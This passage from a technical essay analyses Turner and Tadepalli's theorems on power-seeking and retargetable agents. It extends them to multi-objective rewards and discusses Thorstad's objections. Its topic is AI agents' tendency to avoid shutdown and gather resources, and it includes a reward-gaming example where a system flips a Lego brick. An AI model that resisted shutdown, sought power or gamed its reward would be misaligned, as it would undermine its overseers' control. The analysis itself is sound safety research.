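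The original Pac-Man count is the case where $k = 2$ and $n = 2$, which gives four assignments that favour a fruit.

The theorem fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule whose input lists one number each for the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in that order. It favours the ghost for $(1,3,2)$, $(2,1,3)$ and $(3,2,1)$ and a fruit for the other three arrangements of 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's always turns an arrangement that favours the ghost into one that favours a fruit. But some of these swaps produce the same arrangement. Swapping ghost and cherry in $(1,3,2)$ gives $(3,1,2)$, and so does swapping ghost and apple in $(2,1,3)$. Because of such collisions, only as many arrangements favour a fruit as favour the ghost, rather than twice as many.

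The second condition matters when only some objectives are plausible. If designers fix the ghost's utility at 10, as in the earlier example, every swap that would save Pac-Man produces an objective outside $\Theta$, and the theorem no longer applies.

Theorem 3.6 also answers a question Turner and colleagues left open in 2021, whether more symmetries in an environment guarantee a larger majority. In their eight-state environment, an agent that maximizes average reward can stay forever at $\varnothing$ or at any of three other states. Turner and Tadepalli show that avoiding $\varnothing$ is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier result guaranteed only half.

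The ratio guaranteed by the theorem is always a whole number. If $A$ has two outcomes and $B$ has three, $B$ can contain only one full copy of $A$, so the theorem guarantees only that $B$ does at least as well as $A$. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true ratio in such cases is 3 to 2.

### Rules that do not maximize

To show that particular agents are retargetable, Turner and Tadepalli describe each option as a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A guaranteed cherry, for example, is a lottery with probability 1 on the cherry. They say that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ permutations of the outcomes, each its own inverse, such that each permutation turns $A$ into a different part of $B$ and leaves the other $n-1$ parts unchanged. Each permutation must also leave unchanged the menu $C$ of all lotteries that the agent can bring about.

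Having more options in $B$ isn't enough, as an added example shows. Pac-Man can choose between certain death by ghost and two gambles, one with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple, and the other with these chances reversed. The ghost, cherry and apple have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If the ghost has utility 10, the best gamble is worth $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$. If the ghost has utility 9, the best gamble is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Pac-Man prefers death in both cases, which make up four of the six permutations, although two of his three options keep him alive. The gambles don't contain a copy of death, because swapping ghost and cherry turns certain death into a certain cherry, which isn't one of his options.

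**Proposition A.11** says that when $B$ does contain $n$ copies of $A$, at least $n$ times as many utility functions in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$, for any of these ways of choosing:

- taking a lottery with the highest expected utility, with or without a random choice among ties;
- taking one with the lowest;
- Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of each lottery is proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is its expected utility and a higher "temperature" $T$ makes the choice more random;
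- drawing $k$ lotteries at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, which means choosing at random among all lotteries whose expected utility reaches a threshold;
- quantilizing, which means choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ of lotteries, ranked by expected utility.

The last two are attempts to limit how hard an agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers.

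Under all of these rules, Pac-Man's chance of survival depends only on whether the ghost has the highest, middle or lowest utility, so each column in the table below covers two of the six permutations. The first four rows give Turner and Tadepalli's numbers, and the last two are added illustrations.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Survival if ghost has 10 | Survival if ghost has 5 | Survival if ghost has 0 |
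|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, $T = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Quantilizing, $q = 1/2$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |

For the best of two draws, Pac-Man draws twice from the three outcomes, with replacement. He misses the best outcome both times with probability $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$, which is his chance of surviving if the ghost has 10. The quantilizer's top half contains all of the best outcome's third and half of the middle outcome's third, so it picks the best outcome with probability $2/3$ and the middle one with probability $1/3$.

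Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under each of their four rules. This is wrong for the satisficer. With their threshold of 3, it accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 but not the one worth 0. If the ghost is worth 0, Pac-Man is certain to survive. Otherwise he chooses at random between the ghost and one fruit, so he survives with probability one half. Survival is therefore strictly likelier than death in two of the six permutations and equally likely in the other four. The proposition still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many permutations strictly favour survival as strictly favour death, and none favour death.

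On average, satisficers are as likely to survive as maximizers, since every row of the table averages $2/3$. An agent that responds only to the utilities gives each outcome the same average chance over the six permutations, and two of the three outcomes are fruit. The rules differ only in how they spread that chance across objectives. A maximizer is certain to die under some objectives and to survive under others, whereas the satisficer in the table always has at least a $1/2$ chance of surviving.

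The result also depends on the threshold. At 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so the satisficer behaves just like a maximizer. At 0, all three outcomes qualify, so it survives with probability $2/3$ whatever the objective. At 11, no outcome qualifies, and the formal definition gives each one a probability of 0, so it doesn't specify what the agent does. If the designers have the agent shut down in that case, they have added a preference for shutdown that doesn't come from the utilities.

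These results concern tendencies, and for the satisficer the tendency includes many ties, since it is as likely to die as to survive under four of the six objectives. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad discusses Turner and Tadepalli's results and raises five challenges to many theorems of this kind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one. The satisficer result is at best weak support for a strong version.

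### Any rule based on expected utility

The rules in Proposition A.11 are special cases of a broader result. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule EU-determined, short for "determined by expected utility", if we can calculate its output from the expected utilities of the lotteries and the number of lotteries in each set. In symbols, for a set $X$ of lotteries from the menu $C$,

$$f(X, C \mid \mathbf{u}) = g^{|X|,|C|}\left([\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{u}]_{\mathbf{x}\in X},\, [\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{u}]_{\mathbf{c}\in C}\right).$$

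Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of utilities, one for each outcome, and $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{u}$ is the expected utility of lottery $\mathbf{x}$. The square brackets stand for an unordered collection of numbers, which may contain repeats. The function $g$ can be any function whose output is a probability of choosing something in $X$.

By Theorem A.13, if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and the permutations leave the menu unchanged, then in each orbit, every EU-determined rule favours $B$ over $A$ for at least $n$ times as many utility functions as it favours $A$ over $B$. This holds even if the rule isn't sensible. For example, if Pac-Man always takes the outcome with the middle utility, he dies only when the ghost has utility 5, which is again two of the six permutations.

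The proof resembles the one for POWER. Suppose that the agent favours $A$ under $\mathbf{u}$, and let $\phi$ be one of the permutations. Leaving out $C$, which stays the same throughout,

$$f(A \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) = f(\phi\cdot A \mid \mathbf{u}) \leq f(B \mid \mathbf{u}) < f(A \mid \mathbf{u}) = f(\phi\cdot A \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) \leq f(B \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}).$$

The strict inequality holds by assumption. The two equalities hold because permuting the lotteries and the utilities together leaves every expected utility unchanged. The other two inequalities hold because $\phi\cdot A$ is contained in $B$, and enlarging a set can't lower the probability that the agent chooses something from it. So the agent favours $B$ under $\phi\cdot\mathbf{u}$. Since each permutation leaves the other copies in place, different permutations give different utility functions, as Theorem 3.6 requires.

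The corresponding inequalities in the proof about POWER relied on the fact that an extra option can't lower the maximum. Here they rely on a basic fact about probability and don't involve a maximum.

The theorem also applies to agents that mix decision rules. If an agent satisfices half the time and uses Boltzmann choice the other half, its choices still depend only on expected utilities.

Theorem 3.6 covers some agents that Theorem A.13 doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner with five actions, each with a fixed reward that it doesn't know at first. Over 100 trials, it mostly repeats the action that has given the highest reward so far, but it explores with probability $\varepsilon$. It then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. They show that it learns the best action with probability at least $1 - (1 - \varepsilon/4)^{100}$, which is about 92% if $\varepsilon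 = 0.1$. What it learns depends partly on chance, but they prove that it is retargetable from any one action to the other four in four ways. This doesn't establish whether training in more realistic settings produces retargetable agents.

### Rules that escape

The simplest exception is an agent that always makes the same choice. If Pac-Man runs into the ghost and dies whatever his utilities are, rearranging them doesn't change his choice. Turner and Tadepalli call this kind of decision rule "stubborn".

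A much smaller bias can also be enough. To add another example, suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0. The orbit then has three members. The ghost ties with a fruit for first place in two of them and comes last in the third. If Pac-Man tosses a coin to break ties, he survives half the time in the first two cases and always in the third, as we would expect from Proposition A.11. If he breaks ties in the ghost's favour, he dies in two cases out of three. He still maximizes utility perfectly, but his tie-break depends on *which* outcomes have the highest utility. He still survives in four of the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0, but the theorem's conclusion has to hold in every orbit.

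Theorem A.13 requires a permutation-equivariant rule, one where swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps the agent's choices. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each option's probability before utilities are considered, and draws from its top fraction. It meets the requirement only if the base distribution is uniform, which is the only case Proposition A.11 covers. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any base distribution in which every option in $B$ is at least as likely as every option in $A$.

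A base distribution that favours $A$ can reverse the tendency. Suppose it gives the ghost 80% and each fruit 10%, and that $q = 1/2$. If the ghost has the highest utility, it fills the entire top half, and Pac-Man dies for certain. If it comes second, the best fruit takes 10 of the top 50 percentage points and the ghost takes the other 40, so he dies with probability 80%. Even if the ghost comes last, it fills the remaining 30 points, and he dies with probability 60%. Death is more likely than survival in all six permutations. This agent still has a scalar utility function and prefers higher utility, so a built-in bias toward shutdown can remove the tendency without a second objective.

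An agent that maximizes a scalar reward can also be retargetable over actions instead of outcomes, and then it may not tend to stay alive. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts above a ladder and can go up, down, left or right or jump. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that he will die unless he climbs down at once. If the reward depends only on the immediate action, and each action has a different reward, then each action is best equally often over an orbit of reward functions. Four of the five actions kill him, so an agent that takes the best-rewarded action dies for most reward functions. If the scalar reward depends on where he ends up instead, an agent that maximizes it tends to climb down, because staying alive gives him many more places to end up.

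The same distinction applies to random behaviour. An agent that picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about tends to survive, but one that presses buttons at random probably won't. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The results don't require the agent to choose well, but every rule in Proposition A.11 assumes that it can carry out whatever it chooses. Theorem 3.6 allows for less capable agents, but an agent that never reaches the outcomes in $B$ isn't retargetable toward them.

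Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results are not worrying or do not apply. The AI may be aligned with human interests, as with a map-making robot that we want to keep running. Its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable over actions rather than final outcomes, which Turner and Tadepalli consider less worrying but also less useful. They also do not see how to apply Theorem 3.6 to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

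### Where a single number still comes in

Theorem A.13 assumes that an agent gives each outcome one utility number and averages these numbers over the probabilities in a lottery. It also assumes that the agent's choice depends only on these averages and the number of options. The stubborn agent, the biased tie-breaker and the quantilizer with a lopsided base distribution all satisfy the first assumption but violate the second.

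Theorem 3.6 makes neither assumption. Its input can be anything whose parts we can permute, and the only number it requires for each set is $f$, which describes the agent's behaviour rather than its goals. Its proof allows an input that gives each outcome several values. But the theorem applies to such an agent only if its way of choosing is retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli do not show this for any agent that keeps several values separate. Their example with several quantities is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, but the reward function adds these into one number. So the theorems do not require a maximizer, but whether they require a scalar depends on how an agent with several values per outcome chooses.

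## Giving each outcome several values instead of one

The two-objective rewards invented earlier for Pac-Man fit into a table with one row for each outcome and one column for each objective.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 10 | 1 |
| Cherry | 5 | 8 |
| Apple | 0 | 3 |

A table like this, $U$, has $d$ rows for the outcomes and $k$ columns for the objectives. An ordinary utility function is a table with one column. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of their paper, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) mention multi-objective problems only to distinguish them from their own. Multi-objective problems require balancing several objectives, whereas Turner and colleagues study how an environment determines the ability to achieve objectives in general. But much of the later proof about retargetable agents works for a table with any number of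 columns.

A permutation moves whole rows. Swapping the ghost with the cherry gives the ghost $(5,8)$ and the cherry $(10,1)$, and the apple keeps $(0,3)$. The orbit of this table has six members, as before.

An option $\mathbf{x}$ is still a lottery over outcomes, but its value $\mathbf{x}^{\top}U$ is now a list of $k$ averages, one for each objective. A gamble with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple has value $0.6 \times (5,8) + 0.4 \times (0,3) = (3,6)$.

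### The proof with several columns

Suppose we swap the ghost and the cherry in both the table and the gamble. The gamble now has a 60% chance of the ghost, which now carries $(5,8)$, so its value is still $(3,6)$. The same holds for any permutation. If $\mathbf{P}$ is the matrix that carries it out, then

$$(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{x})^{\top}(\mathbf{P}U) = \mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}U = \mathbf{x}^{\top}U,$$

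because $\mathbf{P}^{\top}\mathbf{P}$ is the identity matrix. Turner and Tadepalli use this step in their Lemma B.11 for a single column $\mathbf{u}$. It doesn't depend on how many columns there are.

Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of options from a menu $C$, and let $p(X \mid U)$ be the probability that the agent chooses something in $X$ when its table is $U$. The derivation needs three assumptions:

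- The agent's choice depends only on the vector values of the options and on how many options each set contains.
- There is a permutation $\phi$ that is its own inverse and leaves the menu $C$ unchanged.
- $\phi$ turns every option in $A$ into an option in $B$.

Now suppose that the agent favours $A$, so $p(A \mid U) > p(B \mid U)$. Then

$$p(B \mid \phi U) \geq p(\phi A \mid \phi U) = p(A \mid U) > p(B \mid U) \geq p(\phi A \mid U) = p(A \mid \phi U).$$

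The proof follows the same steps as the scalar one, except that the equalities now rely on unchanged vector values instead of unchanged expected utilities. So $\phi$ turns every table that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and every orbit has at least as many tables that favour $B$ as favour $A$.

If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, the ratio is at least $n$ to one, provided that two of the permutations never produce the same table. Suppose that they did, so that $\phi_i U' = \phi_j U''$, where the agent favours $A$ under both $U'$ and $U''$. Write $B_j$ for the copy $\phi_j A$, which $\phi_i$ leaves in place. Then

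$$p(A \mid U'') = p(B_j \mid \phi_j U'') = p(B_j \mid \phi_i U') = p(B_j \mid U') \leq p(B \mid U') < p(A \mid U').$$

The same argument with the roles reversed gives $p(A \mid U') < p(A \mid U'')$, which is a contradiction.

This proof is the same as Turner and Tadepalli's, except that the table has $k$ columns instead of one. They state Theorem A.13 only for a single column, but their more general Lemma B.9 allows any set of inputs that is closed under permutation, meaning that permuting a member always gives a member of the set. Tables with $k$ columns form such a set, so the extension needs only the line of matrix algebra above. The extension appears to be unpublished.

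The proof compares only probabilities of choosing something, so it doesn't matter whether $(10,1)$ is better than $(5,8)$, or whether the agent ranks them at all. Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligence developed for several rewards also works for one, and that the reverse is not true. They may be right about intelligence, but this proof does carry over from one reward to several.

In an extreme hypothetical case, Pac-Man has three objectives and prefers one outcome to another if it is better on at least two of them, so no single number could represent his preferences.

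| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cherry | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He prefers the ghost to the cherry (better on objectives 1 and 3), the cherry to the apple (1 and 2) and the apple to the ghost (2 and 3). These preferences run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Suppose he picks the outcome that wins the most comparisons and breaks ties at random. Each outcome wins one comparison, so he picks each with probability $1/3$. The preferences stay circular however the rows are arranged, so he survives with probability $2/3$ under all six tables, even though Omohundro would consider him irrational.

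The proof doesn't require the agent to average over a gamble's outcomes either. An agent might instead judge a gamble by the probability that both objectives end up above 4. For the gamble above, that probability is 60%, the chance that Pac-Man gets the cherry, although the average on the first objective is only 3. So this agent's choice doesn't depend only on $\mathbf{x}^{\top}U$. But permuting the gamble and the table together also preserves the probability of ending up with each row, so the proof still works.

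The result also holds if each column is permuted separately. This case matters because developers might get the two objectives wrong independently, whereas moving whole rows keeps each outcome's value on the first objective tied to its value on the second. With three different numbers in each column, separate permutations produce $6 \times 6 = 36$ tables. These divide into six orbits of six tables each, with the rows moving together within each orbit. The conclusion holds in every orbit, so it also holds for the full set of 36 tables.

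Vamplew and colleagues list greater flexibility in adapting to changes in goals as an advantage of vector-valued rewards, which is close to the retargetability that the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another, and they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. If multi-objective agents are easier to redirect, that is a reason to expect the theorem to cover more of them.

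### Each outcome's average chance

The count shows how many tables favour survival, but not by how much. An average over the orbit is sometimes more informative, and is even easier to calculate.

Suppose that an agent can bring about any of $d$ outcomes for certain and always picks exactly one, using a permutation-equivariant rule. Let $q_i(U)$ be the probability that it picks outcome $i$, and let $\phi$ swap outcomes $i$ and $j$. Then $q_i(U) = q_j(\phi U)$. As $U$ runs through every table in the orbit, so does $\phi U$, so

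$$\sum_{U} q_i(U) = \sum_{U} q_j(\phi U) = \sum_{U} q_j(U).$$

Every outcome therefore has the same average probability. The $d$ probabilities add up to 1, so this average is $1/d$, whatever the number of objectives.

Turner and colleagues proved a scalar result of this kind in the early version of their paper. They drew every state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution and considered very far-sighted agents that always end up staying in one state. The probability that an optimal agent ends up in a given group of states is that group's share of all the states where it could stay. They applied this to a small grid world with eleven such states, taken from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, and found that avoiding one particular state is optimal for $10/11$ of reward functions.

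With vector-valued rewards, any equivariant rule for choosing one of the eleven states avoids any given state with an average probability of $10/11$ over each orbit. This holds for any number of objectives, and whether the agent optimizes or votes among them. So adding objectives can't lower such an agent's average chance of survival, though it can change how that chance is spread across tables, as satisficing did with a single utility function.

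The assumption that the agent always picks something matters more when there are several objectives, because the agent may find no outcome acceptable. If the average probability that it makes no choice is $r$, it chooses each outcome with an average probability of $(1-r)/d$. What happens to the agent when it makes no choice must then be specified separately from the table.

The average also extends to lotteries. If $B$ contains $n$ non-overlapping copies of $A$, each copy has the same average probability as $A$, so the average probability of $B$ is at least $n$ times that of $A$.

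### POWER needs a score

Thorstad separates two claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. The theorem about $p(X \mid U)$ concerns what agents choose, whereas POWER measures how well they could do.

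To extend POWER to several objectives, we have to choose how to turn each list of values into one number. POWER averages the largest value that the agent can get, and there is no largest value among $(10,1)$, $(5,8)$ and $(0,3)$. How much an extra option is worth depends on this choice.

The simplest case is an agent that can move in one step to any of $n$ states and then stay there. Suppose each state's value on each objective is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With a single objective, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, as before, so adding a second state raises it by $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$.

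The larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$. If both scores come from the same distribution, the second option therefore raises the expected best score by half the average gap between them. Two uniform draws differ by $1/3$ on average, so the second option adds $1/6$.

Suppose instead that the agent has two objectives and scores a state by the mean of its two values. The chance that this score is below $x$ is $2x^2$ for $x$ up to $1/2$ and $1 - 2(1-x)^2$ above that. Squaring this gives the chance that both of two scores are below $x$, and the average of the larger score is

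$$1 - \int_0^{1/2} 4x^4\,dx - \int_{1/2}^{1}\left(1-2(1-x)^2\right)^2 dx = 1 - \frac{1}{40} - \frac{43}{120} = \frac{37}{60}.$$

One option alone averages $1/2$, so the second adds $37/60 - 30/60 = 7/60$.

If the agent scores a state by the *lower* of its two values, the chance that the score exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^2$, and one option averages $\int_0^1 (1-x)^2\,dx = 1/3$. With two options, the average is

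$$1 - \int_0^1 \left(1-(1-x)^2\right)^2 dx = 1 - \frac{8}{15} = \frac{7}{15},$$

so the second option adds $7/15 - 5/15 = 2/15$.

The second option therefore adds about 0.167 with one objective, 0.117 with the mean of two and 0.133 with the minimum of two. The gain is smaller with two objectives but still positive. The same formulas give the POWER of agents with more options.

| Number of options | One objective | Mean of two | Minimum of two |
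|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.730 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.912 |

An agent with two objectives can gain more from extra options than an agent with one, even though the second row may seem to show the opposite. From one option to a hundred, POWER rises by 0.49 with one objective and by 0.58 with the minimum of two. An agent that judges each state by its worse objective starts from a lower level because a single random state is usually bad in at least one respect, and it needs more options to find a state that is good in both. From the fourth option onwards, each extra option raises POWER more for this agent than for the agent with one objective.

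An agent that can reach nearly every outcome has little need to trade its objectives off against each other. This fits an argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of future agents if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

The size of the gain also depends on the number of objectives and how they are related. With the mean of a hundred independent objectives, most states score close to $1/2$, so a second option adds only about 0.016. If there are two exactly opposed objectives, so that a state worth $v$ on one is worth $1-v$ on the other, every state has a mean of $1/2$ and a second option adds nothing. If states are scored by the minimum of those two objectives instead, a second option adds $1/12$.

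None of this affects the count, because a maximizer takes the better option however small the difference. A hundred objectives therefore give the same ratio as one. But if keeping the second option open reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 per step, an agent with one objective should still keep it open, since it gains 0.167 on average before the penalty, while an agent that averages a hundred objectives gains only 0.016 and should not. Several objectives can therefore weaken the incentive to gain power, even where they don't change the tendency to choose it when there is no penalty.

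### Three ways the derivation can fail

The derivation fails if the permitted tables are not closed under permutation, if the larger set of options contains no copy of the smaller one, or if the agent's rule treats some outcome specially.

Whether swaps lead out of the permitted set depends on what the designers might plausibly write down. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) keeps Turner and Tadepalli's condition on such swaps. Suppose Pac-Man's second objective is to accept death, which always gives the ghost 1 and each fruit 0, while his first objective can give the three outcomes 10, 5 and 0 in any order. He picks whichever outcome is best on the second objective and uses the first only to break ties, so he dies under all six permitted tables. His rule treats every outcome alike, but swapping the ghost's row with the cherry's would make the second objective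 give the cherry 1 and the ghost 0, which isn't permitted.

The permitted set can also be closed under some swaps but not others. If the second objective gives 1 to both the ghost and the cherry and 0 to the apple, swapping the ghost's row with the cherry's always gives another permitted table. This guarantees that Pac-Man survives in at least as many permitted tables as he dies in, but not that he survives in twice as many. With the same rule as before, he dies in exactly three of the six tables.

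Thorstad's main example against Goal Pursuit is robbing a bank. He has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He presents this as a consequence of having several goals. In terms of the table, though, he refrains because those values count against robbery in particular. Rearranging the rows would produce people who are as scrupulous about depositing money as he is about robbery, and who have no objection to theft. If we exclude such people, the theorem no longer applies to him. But the same would be true if he combined all of his values into a single number that was always low for robbery, so the result depends on the fixed content of his values rather than on how many he has.

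Thorstad's stronger objection is that even Goal Pursuit wouldn't be enough to establish the catastrophic conclusion, because it doesn't specify how much power agents would pursue. The vector version of the theorem doesn't specify this either.

A copy is usually missing because of the environment. The earlier example with two 60/40 gambles fails in the same way with any number of objectives. But having several objectives can also remove a copy that was good enough for a scalar maximizer. For example, when an agent can stay in either of two states, two objectives can make alternating between them strictly best, which a scalar reward never does.

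For example, suppose an agent can go left or right. On the left, it can stay at $P$, stay at $Q$, or alternate between them. On the right, it can stay at $X$, $Y$ or $Z$ but can't move between them. If the agent maximizes the average of a single reward and the five rewards are all different, the best state is on the right in three-fifths of the orbit.

Now suppose one state has the reward $(1,0)$, another has $(0,1)$ and the other three have $(0,0)$. There are $5 \times 4 = 20$ such reward tables. The agent follows a fixed policy, without randomizing, and maximizes the lower of its two long-run average rewards. In two of the tables, the nonzero rewards are at $P$ and $Q$, and alternating between them gives the agent $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$, for a score of $1/2$. Every other policy in those two tables scores 0, as does every policy in the other 18. The left side is therefore better than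 the right in two tables and tied with it in the rest.

This doesn't mean the agent generally tends to go left. If one state has the reward $(1,1)$ and the rest have $(0,0)$, the agent goes right in three of the five cases. But the theorem no longer guarantees a majority for the right, because no option there corresponds to alternating. Letting the agent alternate between $X$ and $Y$ would restore the copy and the guarantee.

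Special treatment of an outcome is a property of the agent's rule, like the stubbornness and biased tie-breaks discussed earlier. An agent with several objectives can also do this less obviously, by judging different outcomes by different objectives. In the table at the start of this section, suppose Pac-Man judges the ghost by its first number and each fruit by its second. If the ghost has $(10,1)$, it scores 10 and the best fruit scores 8. If the ghost has $(5,8)$, it scores 5 and the best fruit scores 3. A fruit wins only if the ghost has $(0,3)$. Each case covers two of the six tables, so he dies in four of them, even though he sees the same numbers as before and always picks the highest score.

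When the objectives don't settle which outcome is better, there is also more room to treat particular outcomes specially. With five independent objectives, one of two random outcomes beats the other on all five only one time in sixteen. The rest of the time, the agent needs a further rule to choose between them, and a rule that defaults to a particular outcome, such as shutting down, is not permutation-equivariant.

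## Objectives added together with weights

When several objectives don't settle which outcome is better, the most common further rule is to multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. This is linear scalarization. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the reward at state $s$ becomes

$$R(s) = w_1 R_1(s) + w_2 R_2(s) + \dots + w_k R_k(s).$$

Hayes and colleagues assume the weights are positive and sum to 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes adding objectives with weights as simple and intuitive, and *gTLO* (2022) notes that it combines easily with conventional reinforcement learning methods. The method is most natural when the objectives have prices, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of objectives that are resources people can buy or sell on an open market.

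Once the designers fix the weights, the agent has an ordinary scalar reward. Let $U$ be the table with one row per state and one column per objective, and let $\mathbf{f}$ be a policy's visit distribution. Then

$$\mathbf{f}^{\top}(U\mathbf{w}) = (\mathbf{f}^{\top}U)\mathbf{w},$$

so it makes no difference whether we combine the objectives at each state and then add up over time, or the other way round. The results of Turner and colleagues apply to the list $U\mathbf{w}$ just as they apply to any other reward function, even if it combines fifty objectives.

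Adding objectives together with weights changes which other objectives count as variants of this one. Take the earlier Pac-Man table, with $(10,1)$ for death by ghost, $(5,8)$ for the cherry and $(0,3)$ for the apple. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give scores of 7.3, 5.9 and 0.9, so the ghost wins. If we rearrange these scores among the outcomes, the ghost is best in two of the six arrangements, as it would be with any three different scores. If the designers instead keep the table and swap the weights, the scores are 3.7, 7.1 and 2.1, and the cherry wins. There are then two variants, and death is best in one of them. The apple can't win under any positive weights, because the cherry beats it on both objectives.

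### Objectives that someone could write down

Turner has criticized his own theorems for counting scrambled objectives that nobody would write down. Designers reward things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats, a touchdown in football or a solved Rubik's cube. Turner and Tadepalli say that a typical reward function over game screens would look like random noise to a human.

Excluding the noise still leaves some bad objectives. Thorstad describes a system whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick, which is a plausible thing to reward, but the system learned to turn the brick upright and let it fall.

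Turner therefore considers featurized rewards. A feature is a measurement of a state, such as the number of keys the agent holds. If $\text{feat}(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\alpha$ lists their weights, the reward is $\text{feat}(s)^{\top}\alpha$, so states with the same features always get the same reward. The formula is linear scalarization again, with features as the objectives, except that Turner also allows negative weights. The variants of a reward function are now the rearrangements of its weights.

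This can strengthen the tendency to keep options open. In one of Turner's small grid worlds, an agent can end up in two places on the left or three on the right. If every state can have its own reward, this is the earlier case of two outcomes against three, where the guaranteed ratio is only one to one. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The left has a triangle and a blank square, and the right has a circle, a star and a blank square. If the triangle has the highest weight, swapping its weight with the circle's or the star's makes going right better. At least twice as many arrangements of the weights therefore favour the right as favour the left. This ratio is higher than even the 3 to 2 that Turner and Tadepalli conjecture for unrestricted rewards.

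Other features weaken the tendency. If the only two features are whether the agent is alive and whether it is dead, swapping their weights turns a reward for living into an equal reward for dying. The guaranteed ratio of weightings that favour survival to those that favour death is then one to one. With rewards over individual states, the ratio might be a thousand to one.

Turner also gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping two groups of states and then reading off the features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping some of them. In matrix form, let $F$ have a row of features for each state, let $P$ swap the states and let $Q$ swap the features. The condition is $PF = FQ$, and it implies

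$$P(F\alpha) = F(Q\alpha).$$

The rearranged reward on the left is therefore one that a designer could have written, using the same features with different weights.

The condition can fail even in a map that looks symmetrical. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to $(-1,0)$ and then $(-1,-1)$, and going right leads to $(1,0)$ and then $(1,1)$. Swapping the two coordinates doesn't turn either left place into a right one. The agent goes left if both weights are negative and right if both are positive, and the swap doesn't change its choice in either case.

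The earlier condition that swapped objectives must also be plausible applies only to objectives that favour the smaller set of outcomes. Adding another plausible objective that favours survival therefore can't break the guarantee, but adding one that favours shutdown can.

Turner's discussion of the strategy game StarCraft II is less formal. He imagines training an agent on a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game, against a fixed opponent. If all the weights are zero, training has no effect and the agent soon loses. If all of them are negative, he expects it to learn to throw its resources away, after which losing doesn't lower its reward. If any weight is positive, he expects it to gather as much of that resource as it can. Rearranging the weights doesn't change which case applies, because a list with a positive entry still has one afterward. Counting the rearrangements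 in an orbit that lead the agent to gather resources therefore adds nothing here. The result depends on whether a designer would choose a positive weight, which seems very likely.

One reader objected that an agent with negative weights might also seek power. If it began with a large stock of resources, it might build infrastructure to spend them faster, or cripple its opponent so that nobody could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but not in StarCraft II with its usual small stock of starting resources.

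Turner later called the analysis correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because a reward function shapes an agent during training and need not become the agent's goal. His paper with Tadepalli partly avoids this problem by treating the weights as inputs to a training process and examining how the trained agent behaves.

### Four weights in Montezuma's Revenge

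Turner and Tadepalli apply this approach to Montezuma's Revenge. Their reward is a weighted sum of the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets in the agent's inventory on the final screen, with weights such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. They ask whether training on this reward produces an agent that leaves the first room.

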